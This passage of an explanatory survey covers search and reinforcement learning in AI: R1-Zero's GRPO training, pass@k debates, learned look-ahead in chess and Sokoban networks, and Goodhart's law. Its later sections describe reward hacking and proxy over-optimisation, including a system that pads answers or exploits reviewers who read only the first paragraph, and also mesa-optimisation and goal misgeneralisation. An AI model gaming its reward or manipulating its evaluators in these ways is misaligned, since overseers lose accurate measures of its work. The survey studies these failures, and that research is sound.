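The ratings are estimates from games against Stockfish at various strengths. They somewhat overstate the search's strength, because the reference ratings come from fast games and the language model could not have kept to those time limits. The steady rise in rating with more simulations is firmer evidence that search helps. Search also helped in Connect Four, Hex and chess with shuffled starting positions.

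In *internal search*, the language model does the whole search itself in one stretch of text. Schultz and colleagues wrote out minimax trees as text, labelled the positions with Stockfish, and trained a model to produce such trees. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. The model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and its play improved as the trees got larger. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 best. After looking one step further along three lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

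This success suggests that tree search fails elsewhere for reasons other than the language model. Most chess positions allow only a few dozen moves, and Stockfish supplied reliable values for mid-game positions. Nobody has an equivalent evaluator for half-finished arguments. Schultz and colleagues list the lack of one as an open problem, along with their model's inability to hold a conversation, since they trained it only on games.

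### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek's successful method does not score partial answers at all. The language model writes complete solutions, a program checks the final result, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The objective is the average reward

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

where x is a question, y is an answer written by the model with parameters θ, and r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known solution. In programming, it runs the code on test cases.

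R1-Zero, the purest version of DeepSeek's system, started from a language model trained on ordinary text and code, with no worked examples of how to reason. For each question it wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), then gave answer i the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the rewards of the 16 answers. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive weight and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. GRPO limits the size of each change and adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, much like the damping used in Stratego. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the weights are zero and the question teaches nothing. The questions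 therefore need to be of suitable difficulty, as opponents do in self-play.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Voting over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model wrote 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total, close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Its reasoning became longer, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. Training did not reward these habits directly, because the reward depended only on the answer and its format.

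Success depended on the starting model. With general-purpose models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the same kind of training gave no useful improvement, and the longer answers became repetitive. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics did improve, to 22.3% on the AIME. DeepSeek chose a version of this model from before OpenAI released o1, so it could not have learned its methods from the text of earlier reasoning models.

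The method uses each attempt inefficiently. According to the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, an answer may contain more than 100,000 tokens, and the reward does not show which of them mattered. In a successful answer, a wrong turn gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. AlphaZero's search gives a separate and usually better target at every move, even before the game is over.

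### New ability or better odds

R1-Zero's score rose fivefold, but a higher score can come about in two ways. The training may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may have made it solve reliably what it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, the expected value is

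pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is how training can raise the score on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems within reach:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original base models, using two model families with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.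 The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images, and six different training algorithms gave similar results.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

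Yue and colleagues found that the base model already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of solvable problems. DeepSeek's results also favour distillation for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on the AIME with its own reinforcement learning and 72.6% when it learned from R1's answers instead.

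The best-known opposing result is ProRL, a 2025 study in which Nvidia researchers trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems on which the base model had failed every time. Later work helps to explain how both findings can be right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports similar gains and losses for standard GRPO, which lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones.

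Coverage does not always fall during training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Its accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still argue that training only makes existing knowledge easier to reach, because the base model could already solve nearly everything. They also found no improvement in how clearly the network's activations showed where a line of reasoning went wrong. But a three-point gain by a small model on easy problems is a weak test of whether training can create new ability.

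*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports increases in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. Its method gives the model teacher guidance on problems near or beyond its limit, so the new ability may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions whether the two explanations are opposed. A long solution succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is about one in 20 million. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, that chance rises to 78%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

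The choice of k matters for the same reason. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even sampling tokens at random would produce a correct solution. If AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37 the reported probability of one in ten thousand, then ten thousand samples would have had a 63% chance of including it at least once, so on a strict enough version of the argument, AlphaGo could already play the move. But the policy network could not have picked it out without the search and the value network. Likewise, a correct answer among 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it.

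The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Yue and colleagues made. Standard training on a fixed set of questions mostly improves reliability, and it often narrows the range of problems the base model could solve. Training that focuses on problems at the edge of the model's ability can extend that range, but these studies used fairly small models, and their results may not hold for the largest systems.

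### Systems that set their own practice tasks

Training at the edge of a model's ability requires a constant supply of new problems, and people have written only so many with checkable answers. Several methods from 2025 therefore have the language model produce its own. In Absolute Zero, one model both invents and solves small programming tasks, such as predicting what a piece of code will output or finding an input that gives a certain result. A Python interpreter runs the code, so it can discard broken tasks and check the solutions. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

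1 − s, or 0 if the solver never succeeds

The proposer earns 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right one time in four and nothing for an impossible task, so it does best with tasks that are hard but possible. The system's developers reported better results on standard tests of programming and mathematics, although the system trained on no tasks written by people.

R-Zero uses one copy of a language model to write mathematics questions and another to answer them. Questions in ordinary language cannot be run like code, so the system takes the solver's most common answer as correct. It rewards the question-writer most when about half the solver's attempts give that answer, but a vote is least reliable on these questions. If 50% of the answers share one mistake and 40% are right, training will reinforce the mistake. The solver improved at first, but the answers taken as correct became less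 accurate with each round as the questions got harder, which limits how long the system can keep training without outside help.

SPIRAL returns to games, with two copies of a language model playing each other at simple text versions of games such as noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker. The rules decide the winner, and the difficulty comes from the opponent, as in AlphaZero. The developers found that scores on mathematics tests rose although the training contained no mathematics. This is evidence that some habits of reasoning carry over from games to mathematics, but a small game offers only a limited range of situations to learn from, however strong the opponent becomes.

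All of these methods let a model practise without new human-written problems, but they start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, rather than with random weights.

### Learning without human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data will not take AI systems much further. A system that imitates people inherits their mistakes and has little left to learn from them once it has absorbed what they know. Silver and Sutton propose systems that learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements in the world, such as a student's exam results or a person's heart rate.

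Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue this at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, describes its aim as systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data" and discover new knowledge for themselves. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six new cofounders, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

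AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for Silver's position, since it beat a program that used the same learning algorithm but began with human games. R1-Zero also offers some support. DeepSeek left out human-written reasoning because that reasoning might have kept the model from finding better methods, and the model learned to reason well without it.

But Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. Two players who place stones at random still produce a winner, so even the first games provide something to learn from. A language model with random weights produces random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰, and every reward is zero until it succeeds. R1-Zero avoids this problem by starting from a model pretrained on human text. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton present as an example of learning from experience,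 also began with human code, mathematical writing and proofs. Even in the game StarCraft II, AlphaStar did very badly without human data.

Human examples can remain useful after that initial stage. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by further training on selected answers and more reinforcement learning. R1 solved 34.4% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 17.1% for R1-Zero. R1 received so much other training that the gain cannot be credited to the examples alone.

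Learning beyond human data is a less demanding aim than learning without any. AlphaGo started from human games and went beyond them with move 37. A system that started without human data would need an environment where unskilled early behaviour sometimes earns a reward and where tasks can keep getting harder for a very long time. Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply its computing power, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it had no product at that point.

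## What makes these methods generalise

A search-and-planning system can generalise in three senses, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. First, the same algorithm can learn several domains, as AlphaZero's did with chess, shogi and Go after very few changes. Second, a single trained system can handle new tasks, which AlphaZero does not do, since the network that learned chess cannot play Go. Third, a strategy found in one situation can work in others. When AlphaZero finds a strong plan in one chess position, whether the strategy works in positions it has never met still has to be tested.

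### One algorithm in many domains

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) uses the history of AI to argue for general methods. Sutton writes that building human knowledge into programs usually gives better results at first, but that general methods overtake these programs as computation gets cheaper. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation is added.

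In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argues that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computing. The chess example is less clear-cut, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search but also had a great deal of chess knowledge built in. AlphaZero fits the argument better, since it did without that knowledge. Sutton gives no way to tell how much computation a new problem will need, and AlphaStar remained very weak at StarCraft II without human games.

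In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice have the same average performance over all possible objectives. This *no-free-lunch theorem* seems to rule out any method that is good at everything. Suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a program may open two of them to look for a 1. It will find one in six of the eight ways to fill the boxes, whichever two it opens, even if it chooses the second after looking in the first.

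The theorem gives equal weight to every possible objective, including the great majority in which one candidate's score gives no information about another's. Real problems usually have more structure. If 1,000 boxes hold numbers that rise to a single peak and then fall, a program can open two neighbouring boxes in the middle, discard the half on the lower side, and repeat. It finds the peak after opening about 20 boxes, while a program that opens them at random needs about 500 on average. The theorem does not refute Sutton's claim, which concerns problems that people work on, but it implies that a general algorithm succeeds partly because those problems have something in common.

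Even general algorithms have usually needed adjusting. Hafner and colleagues point out that moving a reinforcement learning algorithm from video games to robots, for example, takes considerable expertise and computation, so they used the same settings for all of DreamerV3's tasks. People had also designed the learning rule, the formula that determines how a network changes after new experience.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the learning rule. A second network replaces the usual formula. It receives a record of what a game-playing program did and outputs targets for that program's policy and for some additional predictions. Many programs train on different games under this rule, and the system adjusts the second network so that they earn more reward. The researchers did not specify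 what the additional predictions should mean. Under the discovered rule, these predictions identified features of upcoming events, such as large rewards and how varied the program's choices would soon be.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that a version of the rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, where 1 is human level, and beat the rules that people had designed. Since the rule was developed on Atari games, its results on unseen environments are better evidence that it generalises. It also worked on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, on the survival game Crafter, and on the dungeon game NetHack. A second version, developed on a more varied set of environments, performed even better. A program using the rule still had to train from the beginning in each new game. The tests covered only games, where a program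 can get millions of scores quickly.

### Doing the search in advance

A trained network can make some later search unnecessary because it has already learned from earlier searches. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

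Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until play was perfect. It also let a program reach the same strength with about one fifteenth as much search, for example by examining 10 positions per move instead of 150. Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because he had expected search to take much less computation. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Developers train a program once, but it searches at every move, so extra training makes more sense for a program that will play many games.

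Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones. The computation needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step up in board size, for example from 8×8 to 9×9. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar relations between strength and computation in Connect Four and Pentago. However, these findings are about the algorithm, since Jones trained new networks for each board size and no network had to play on a size it had not trained on.

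In chess, a trained network can replace much of the search a program would otherwise do during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations and had it choose moves without any tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes such networks as arguably close to grandmaster strength. Stockfish searched extensively to produce the training data, however, so the result does not show that a program could learn chess this well without search at any stage.

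### Planning on unfamiliar tasks

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the uses of search in MuZero, the AlphaZero successor that learns its own model. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Scores are medians on a scale where an untrained program gets 0% and the full MuZero 100%:

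| Where MuZero uses the full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks only one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To calculate training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, where it produced better targets and more useful experience. Searching after training made a large difference only in Go and in swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright. Training also rarely needed deep search. In Sokoban and Go, looking only two steps ahead produced reasonably strong policies.

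Searching with a learned model helped MuZero only very slightly in unfamiliar mazes when Hamrick and colleagues tested it, and scores dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and then gave it new ones, to test the common argument that planning should help in unfamiliar situations because a program can work out what to do from a model instead of relying on learned responses. Even when the search could use the game's exact rules, MuZero did much worse than a program trained directly on the new mazes.

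The search still depended on a policy and value function learned from the old mazes, and an accurate model could not make up for their errors. Hamrick and colleagues note that if the policy and value function do work in new mazes, it is unclear whether the program needs a model at all.

More varied training is another way to prepare a system for new tasks. DeepMind tried this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), using XLand, a three-dimensional world in which software generates the terrain, objects and goals. Each program received a description of its goal, such as getting a yellow ball close to a purple cube. After training on about 3.4 million different tasks, without tree search, the programs made at least some progress on nearly all the tasks kept back for testing, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The test tasks combined familiar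 kinds of objects and goals in new ways, so the results are good evidence that the training generalises to new tasks within XLand, but much weaker evidence that it generalises to tasks outside it.

### Networks that look ahead

A network that plays well without a search program might rely on many rules of thumb, or it might have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues investigated this in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works like AlphaZero. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not.

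In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although the knight never goes to h4. The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They changed a small detail of each position, ran the network on the changed version, and copied the activations for a single square into its run on the original. Patching the square where White's second move would land, in one of the later layers, was enough to reduce a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, even the most influential other square typically had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

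A simple probe could also read White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, so they claim look-ahead and not search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

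*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing network that had no built-in model or search procedure. Probes trained on the network's activations predicted which way it would later push a box from each square, and together these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The network extended the routes from both ends at once and changed some that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

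Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affected the network's behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one, then altering the activations to represent the long route. When they altered the last layer's activations, the network took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% when they added random numbers of similar size. It pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for the random numbers.

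A network that contains such a procedure may not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace it with a safer move. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

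### The general-purpose search hypothesis

Leela and the Sokoban network each learned to look ahead in one game. Some researchers expect training on a wide enough range of tasks to produce something more flexible. In a 2022 essay, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described *general-purpose search* as a procedure that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it.

He argues that much of the knowledge used in planning is about the world rather than the goal. Someone who knows a town's roads and bus times can use them to get to the dentist or the bakery. A network with many goals could therefore store this knowledge once, along with a single planning procedure, instead of learning separate habits for each goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, likewise argued that varied tasks and a limited network size could both favour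 a learned search, because a search procedure can be much shorter than a list of rules for every situation. The paper called this *mesa-optimisation* and warned that the search might aim at something other than the training objective.

The findings in chess and Sokoban make the hypothesis more plausible, but they do not test its main claim. Each network was trained towards a single goal, and Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's route without changing what counted as solving the level. A direct test would give a network a new kind of goal and check whether the same internal procedure produced the plan. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic system can learn to plan in a generic environment.

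The XLand programs accepted many goals, but their success alone does not show whether they used one planning procedure or many rules of thumb. Reasoning models accept almost any goal a person can put into words. They also learned from an enormous amount of text in which people make plans, so their flexibility is not clear evidence that training on tasks alone produces a general search procedure.

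### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

A system can remain skilful in a new setting and still pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as *goal misgeneralisation*. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

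The objective was correct, since the program received its reward for getting the coin. But "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so more training on those levels could not have taught the program the difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the program missed the coin much less often when they moved the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels.

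KataGo lost to the ring attack because it misjudged which stones were safe. The CoinRun program failed for a different reason, since it had the skill to reach the coin but went to the wrong place. Better planning would not correct a failure like CoinRun's and could make it worse, because a program that is better at getting past obstacles will reach the wrong place more reliably.

### Programs that work beyond the tested cases

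A program found by search may fail on inputs that the evaluator never tried. For example, a program that has to produce the square numbers could store 1, 4, 9 and 16 in a table, or it could calculate n × n. Both get full marks when tested on n from 1 to 4, but only the calculation works for n = 50.

Georgiev and colleagues got more general programs from AlphaEvolve by limiting the examples in its prompt. When they wanted a solution for every problem size, they included earlier best solutions only for small sizes, while the evaluator also tested much larger ones. They suggest that this encourages more fundamental ideas. It probably works because small examples give AlphaEvolve little to copy for the large cases, so it has to find the pattern.

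Giving AlphaEvolve related problems in the same run also helped. In geometry, for instance, the researchers had it arrange different numbers of points in different numbers of dimensions. A method that works for many of these combinations then scores higher than a trick that suits only one. Georgiev and colleagues present both findings as lessons from their experiments, but give no measurements of how much each change helped.

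A solution that passes tests on a range of cases may still rely on tricks that work only in that range. On Nikodym sets, the grid problem where expert hints had helped so much, AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction and improved it slightly, using rules of thumb that happened to work for small primes. Showing that a construction works for infinitely many primes requires a proof.

### Checking must be cheaper than finding

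All of these methods depend on problems where checking a candidate takes much less work than finding a good one directly. To find the factors of 3,599, a person might divide it by each prime in turn and succeed on the seventeenth attempt, with 59. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 59 × 61.

The time each check takes limits how many candidates a search can test. If one candidate in a million is good and each check takes a thousandth of a second, a million checks take about 17 minutes. If each check is a day-long experiment, they take more than 2,700 years when run one after another. AlphaEvolve can use slow checks because it needs only thousands of candidates. Value functions and learned models make checks faster by replacing a full game or a real experiment with an estimate, which may be wrong.

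Search works best when answers are quick to check and the score also distinguishes a near miss from a guess that is far off, as in the example of the boxes with a single peak. Quick checking alone does not make a problem easy. Anyone can check the proposed factors of a number with hundreds of digits by multiplying them, but a wrong guess gives almost no indication of where to look next.

The check must also be available where the system needs to generalise. An algorithm that moves to a new game gets a new score to learn from, so it can correct its mistakes there. The trained CoinRun program received no such correction when the coin moved, and AlphaEvolve's evaluator can test a formula on only finitely many primes. The design of the check also affects what the search finds. Georgiev and colleagues report that some of their evaluators led AlphaEvolve towards trivial solutions, and that a better-designed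 evaluator was key to finding new results.

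## What harder search does to a wrong objective

If an evaluator's scores contain errors, a search tends to pick an overrated candidate, as the delivery robot did with the route through the glass door. A longer search can find candidates that the evaluator overrates even more. Whether more search still improves the results depends on the kind of error.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose each candidate has a true value, which is what people care about, and the evaluator's score is the true value plus a random error. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system generates n candidates and picks the one with the highest score:

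| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Half of the winner's score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. With both means at zero, a candidate with score u has an expected true value of

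u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where V is the true value, X the error and Var the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the score would be real. The best of 100 candidates would then score 5.61 and be worth 1.12.

In this example more search always helps, but the overestimate grows as the true value does. Trusting the score is therefore dangerous. An engineer who needs a true value of 3 would accept the best of 10,000 designs, which scores 5.45, but its true value would usually be less than 3.

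Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

If the size of the errors is known, the scores can be corrected for it. In the first example, halving every score gives the correct expected value for the winner and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some scores are more reliable than others. If the true values have variance 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected value of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies 1.5, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

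### When a few errors are enormous

Now suppose the evaluator is exactly right about 999 candidates in 1,000, but a bug gives each of the others a random bonus of between 100 and a million points that is unrelated to its true value.

| Candidates | True value of winner, normal errors | True value of winner, rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
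| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The evaluator with the bug outperforms the other in short searches. But among 10,000 candidates, at least one almost always has a bonus, and the winner is then worth no more on average than a random candidate. A developer who tested both evaluators on 100 candidates would choose the wrong one for a longer search.

The bug is a simple stand-in for *heavy-tailed* error, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a system that accepts only candidates scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, the expected true value of accepted candidates falls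 back to the average for unselected ones. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a bell curve, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

Harder search can make the result worse, not just fail to improve it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. It finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the goal and the score can become negatively correlated among the top scores, so that a higher score within that group tends to mean a worse candidate.

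### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general observation behind these examples is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about targets in monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. Here they are for a system that writes answers and receives scores from reviewers:

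| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise | The top-scoring answer happened to get a lenient reviewer |
| Extremal | The relation breaks down at extreme values | Longer answers are better up to a page, and the system writes ten pages |
| Causal | Proxy and goal rise together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, and the system adds padding |
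| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the proxy | The system learns that reviewers read only the first paragraph |

The length examples come from Gao and colleagues. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to correct, since a statistical adjustment like the one above is enough. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because the proxy may have worked well on every candidate anyone has examined.

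### Leaving out something people care about

Even a proxy that measures everything it covers without error can do damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the system cannot raise them all forever. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

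In their example, a website recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

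| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true value also rises at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement, but then falls below its starting point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can take a little from it and use the resources to raise the proxy. They also give the conditions under which any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leads to an arbitrarily large loss. Any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Worlds that meet the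 first condition typically have diminishing benefits and rising costs for each attribute.

This holds for every optimisation algorithm that fits the model, but the model assumes that the proxy never changes, that the system optimises it fully, and that the omitted attributes use resources the proxy could use. A chess program's objective omits almost everything people care about, yet the program does no harm because it cannot trade those things for a better position.

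### When a proxy can be exploited at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe regardless of what the algorithm does. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective. With an unhackable proxy, improving the score never makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never ranks a cleaning plan above one that is worth more to the owner.

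The proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and has a true value of 1. The proxy therefore gives the worse policy the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the system can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Restricting the choice to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not change this result. A finite list of policies that do not all behave alike always has a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective, but finding it requires knowing the true objective.

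Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues an excellent policy that no search would find, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem rules out a general promise of safety for imperfect proxies, but how much harm a given search will do with one has to be determined by experiment.

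### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2022, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Developers often train such models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they will prefer. Measuring the damage from its errors required far more human judgements than the researchers could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements.

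They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning. As a measure of search pressure they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For the best of n answers, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed two simple curves:

- Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
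- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

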